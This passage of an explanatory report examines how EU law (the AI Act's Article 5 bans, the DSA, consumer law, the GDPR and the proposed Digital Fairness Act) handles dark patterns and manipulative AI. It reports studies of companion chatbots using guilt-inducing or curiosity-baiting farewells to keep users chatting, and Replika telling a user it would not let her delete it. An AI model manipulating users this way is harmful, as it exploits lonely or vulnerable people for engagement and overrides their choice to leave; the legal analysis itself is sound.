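To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. When participants said goodbye, the chatbot gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People who received the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective one, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, kept them for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain this effect. Anger led people to write more but did not explain longer stays, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants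 repeated that they wanted to go.

This is good evidence of a manipulative technique that affects behaviour, but the study measured engagement, not harm. An extra 82 seconds is a nuisance, and even if the effect lasted and a user said goodbye once every evening, it would add up to about eight hours a year, which is still hardly significant harm in itself. The important question for Article 5(1)(a) is whether such replies make lonely people dependent over months, and experiments with a single short conversation can't answer it.

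User complaints may not reveal the problem either. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. Clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. People recognised the "one more thing" reply, which had held users longest, as more manipulative than the neutral one. But it had neither effect, so it was among the tactics least likely to provoke complaints.

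Boine argues that some AI companions are already illegal under Article 5(1)(a). When she told the companion app Replika that she wanted to delete it because it was hurting her, it answered that it would not let her. She also cites more serious events, including suicide attempts by Replika users after the company ended romantic interactions, and a British man's attempt to assassinate the Queen. These events are clearly grave enough to count as significant harm, but causation is difficult to establish. The suicide attempts followed the removal of a feature, so an authority would have to show that manipulation had made those users dependent and that their dependence led to the attempts.

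Boine thinks legislators should have dropped the harm requirement, because most of the documented harms from AI companions are hard to measure. This is compatible with her view that the ban already covers these products, because a practice can meet a legal test even if authorities will rarely be able to prove that it does.

The user's age may also decide which ban applies. The European Commission says loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation" because anyone can experience it, so an AI companion that exploits a lonely adult has to be judged under Article 5(1)(a). If a companion uses simulated emotions to foster an unhealthy attachment in a child, Article 5(1)(b) can apply. The Commission mentions anxiety, dependency and stunted social development among the harms that may follow.

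## The laws that do cover dark patterns, and enforcement so far

The online shop with the false "only two left" messages probably escapes the AI Act's ban, but almost certainly breaks consumer law. The UCPD forbids traders from misleading consumers about a product, including its availability, if this is likely to lead them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. A customer who buys a lamp because she thinks it is about to sell out has made such a decision. An authority doesn't have to show that she suffered significant harm or that the shop used AI.

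The restarting countdown timer is an even easier case. An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time to rush consumers into a decision. An authority that proves a trader did this doesn't also need to prove that the timer affected anyone's choice.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act and the DSA as "narrow by design", since each concentrates on particular technologies, companies or parts of the market. The UCPD is much broader. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the UCPD, describes that directive as a general safety net against unfair commercial practices. The UCPD applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders based outside it, before, during and after a sale. A hidden cancel button can therefore break it, as can a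 misleading advertisement.

The UCPD may also cover AI companions that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would confirm an existing interpretation of the UCPD, under which continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. On that interpretation, an authority would have to show that the manipulative reply was likely to keep an average user in the conversation, which is roughly what De Freitas and colleagues measured. It would not have to show that anyone became dependent, so the extra 82 seconds could matter a good deal under the UCPD, though they count for little under the AI Act.

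Consumer law doesn't ban persuasion in general either. The UCPD allows ordinary advertising, including exaggerated claims that nobody takes literally. It also doesn't cover the campaign chatbot, because a candidate who asks for votes isn't selling anything to consumers.

### Online platforms and personal data

Article 25 of the DSA comes closest to the general ban on dark patterns that people attribute to the AI Act, but it binds only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish what their users post or offer. A shop that sells its own stock on its own website is not a platform, and most small platforms are exempt.

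Article 25 also leaves out any practice that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the resulting gap deliberate. Authorities will normally have to use consumer law against a marketplace that tricks a consumer into buying something, and data protection law against one that tricks her into giving up personal data.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for a dark pattern. X let anyone buy a blue checkmark and labelled the buyers' accounts as verified without meaningfully checking who was behind them. The Commission found that this deceived users, who could not easily judge whether an account was authentic. The fine also covered two breaches unrelated to dark patterns, concerning X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The deception did not depend on AI, and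 the Commission did not have to prove that any user had suffered significant harm.

The GDPR mainly affects dark patterns through its rules on consent. A company that relies on consent to use personal data needs the person's choice to be free, informed and unambiguous. In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about cookies, the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box did not count as consent. The GDPR also requires a legal basis for profiling, so the lender that secretly infers when people in debt are most anxious may break the law before it sends any offers.

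The three bans on manipulation differ as follows:

| | Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | Article 25 of the DSA | UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Online platforms, except most small ones | Traders dealing with consumers |
| What they must not do | Use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour | Deceive or manipulate users through an interface, or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions | Use misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair commercial practices |
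| Practices left out | Those that fail any of the four conditions | Those that the UCPD or the GDPR covers | Those unrelated to selling to consumers |
| Is AI necessary? | Yes | No | No |
| Is significant harm necessary? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover | Varies by country, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned in coordinated cross-border cases |

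### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which includes a general ban on dark patterns in dealings with consumers. The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, may still change or reject it.

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour by other means. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. An authority would not have to show that the trader used AI or that anyone suffered harm. The article would cover both the shop with its own stock and a companion app that charges for subscriptions.

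The proposal also includes a blacklist of designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. A draft leaked two days earlier listed ten, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the published version would ban, for example, false claims that a product is almost sold out.

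The Commission could add designs to the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should extend to the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones. The power may also face a constitutional objection, because EU legislators cannot delegate the essential elements of a law, and a new outright ban might count as one.

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok were among the companies that told the Commission in a public consultation that existing law already deals with these harms. They have a point about many of the practices, including false scarcity messages, which are already illegal, but their argument is weaker on enforcement. The UCPD is a directive, so each of the 27 member states has written its own version into national law, and the Commission cannot enforce those versions.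 The proposed rules would be a regulation, which applies directly. In serious cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The proposal is weaker on personalised manipulation. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found none in the relevant article. That article restricts only advertising aimed at minors or based on especially sensitive data, such as health information. It would not cover a lender that targets adults because they are in debt, although Article 10 or the general rules on aggressive selling might still apply.

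The proposal could also help people in temporary difficulty, because it counts consumers as vulnerable if a misfortune or circumstance is serious enough to impair their judgement, as well as on grounds of disability, age or credulity. A widower whose chatbot exploits his grief might qualify, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not cover grief.

The proposed measures could prevent consumer losses of 13.7 billion euros a year, including the value of lost time, according to the impact assessment cited in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That is about 30 euros for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. The losses are surely uneven, and some people lose far more. But if much of the total consists of small losses, a law that requires significant harm won't cover most of it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital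 Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

The European Commission says the proposal started from a review of three consumer directives. That review covered 2017 to 2023, before the AI Act existed, and found gaps and legal uncertainty in consumer law. The two laws do differ in the way the table suggests, but the review is not evidence that the Commission thinks the AI Act's ban is too narrow.

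The new rules may also not apply until late 2028. In November 2025 Goodwin thought the law could enter into force by late 2027, and the proposal gives traders another 12 months before it applies.

### The AI Act's other rules on influence

The AI Act itself regulates some persuasive systems that it doesn't ban. Article 50's transparency duties for chatbots have applied since August 2026. The new duties also cover fake or manipulated images, according to a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Article 50 does not limit how hard a sales chatbot may try to persuade a customer once it has disclosed that it is an AI.

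The campaign chatbot also falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI intended to influence how people vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The July 2026 amendment postponed many of these obligations. It also added bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which do not affect dark patterns.

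In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. Its safety chapter lists four risks that providers of these models should assess and keep at an acceptable level: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over the model. The chapter focuses mainly on manipulation that happens on a large scale or targets people who make high-stakes decisions. Under the code, providers should also test and limit a model's ability to persuade, which would have little point if the AI Act banned persuasive AI outright.

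### Who enforces the ban

A company that breaks a ban in Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the bans.

These fines are higher than those under the DSA. But an authority that wants to stop an ordinary dark pattern has good reason to use consumer law instead, because it has less to prove under that law.

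Each member state chooses the market surveillance authorities that enforce the bans. Denmark was the first to pass a law on this, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The law divided the work among three bodies. The main one, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), enforces the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and inferring emotions at work or in education, according to its main guide to the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The Danish data protection authority enforces the bans on certain kinds of crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

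B.T. nevertheless reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. This probably meant a supervisor for the rules that had just begun to apply, such as the disclosure duties, since the agency was already supervising the bans.

### How Denmark applies it

*Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's guide to the ban on manipulation, closely follows the European Commission's test. It lists six conditions where the Commission lists four, but only because it splits the Commission's condition on material distortion into three.

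Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, includes the harm condition in its headline, which describes the banned practice as AI used to harm someone through manipulation. The text below the headline states that all the conditions must be met.

The summary sets a lower threshold for harm than the Commission's Guidelines. Under the summary, the harm must be serious, either for the individual or because it affects many people, while the Guidelines call for significant harm to each individual. If the agency applied its own wording literally, the shop with the false scarcity messages might break the AI Act after all. A one-page summary is weak evidence of how the agency would argue in court, where the Act's own wording would matter far more, but it shows that an authority responsible for enforcing the ban can describe it as covering small losses that add up across many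 people.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the agency had completed its first inspections, which included the telemarketing industry. This does not prove that the agency applied Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, or found a breach of it. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for manipulation because it relies on persuasion, but call centres can also use AI to infer their employees' emotions from their voices, which a different ban generally forbids.

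The AI Act as a whole still seemed largely untested in autumn 2026. On 15 October, *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026), an article in the Danish trade publication Computerworld, described two incidents that could become the EU's first big test under the Act. The Commission had earlier refused to reveal which incidents had led it to hold an extraordinary meeting on AI safety. The article suggests that there had been no major case in the more than 20 months since the bans began to apply, but it doesn't rule out smaller cases or complaints about manipulation.
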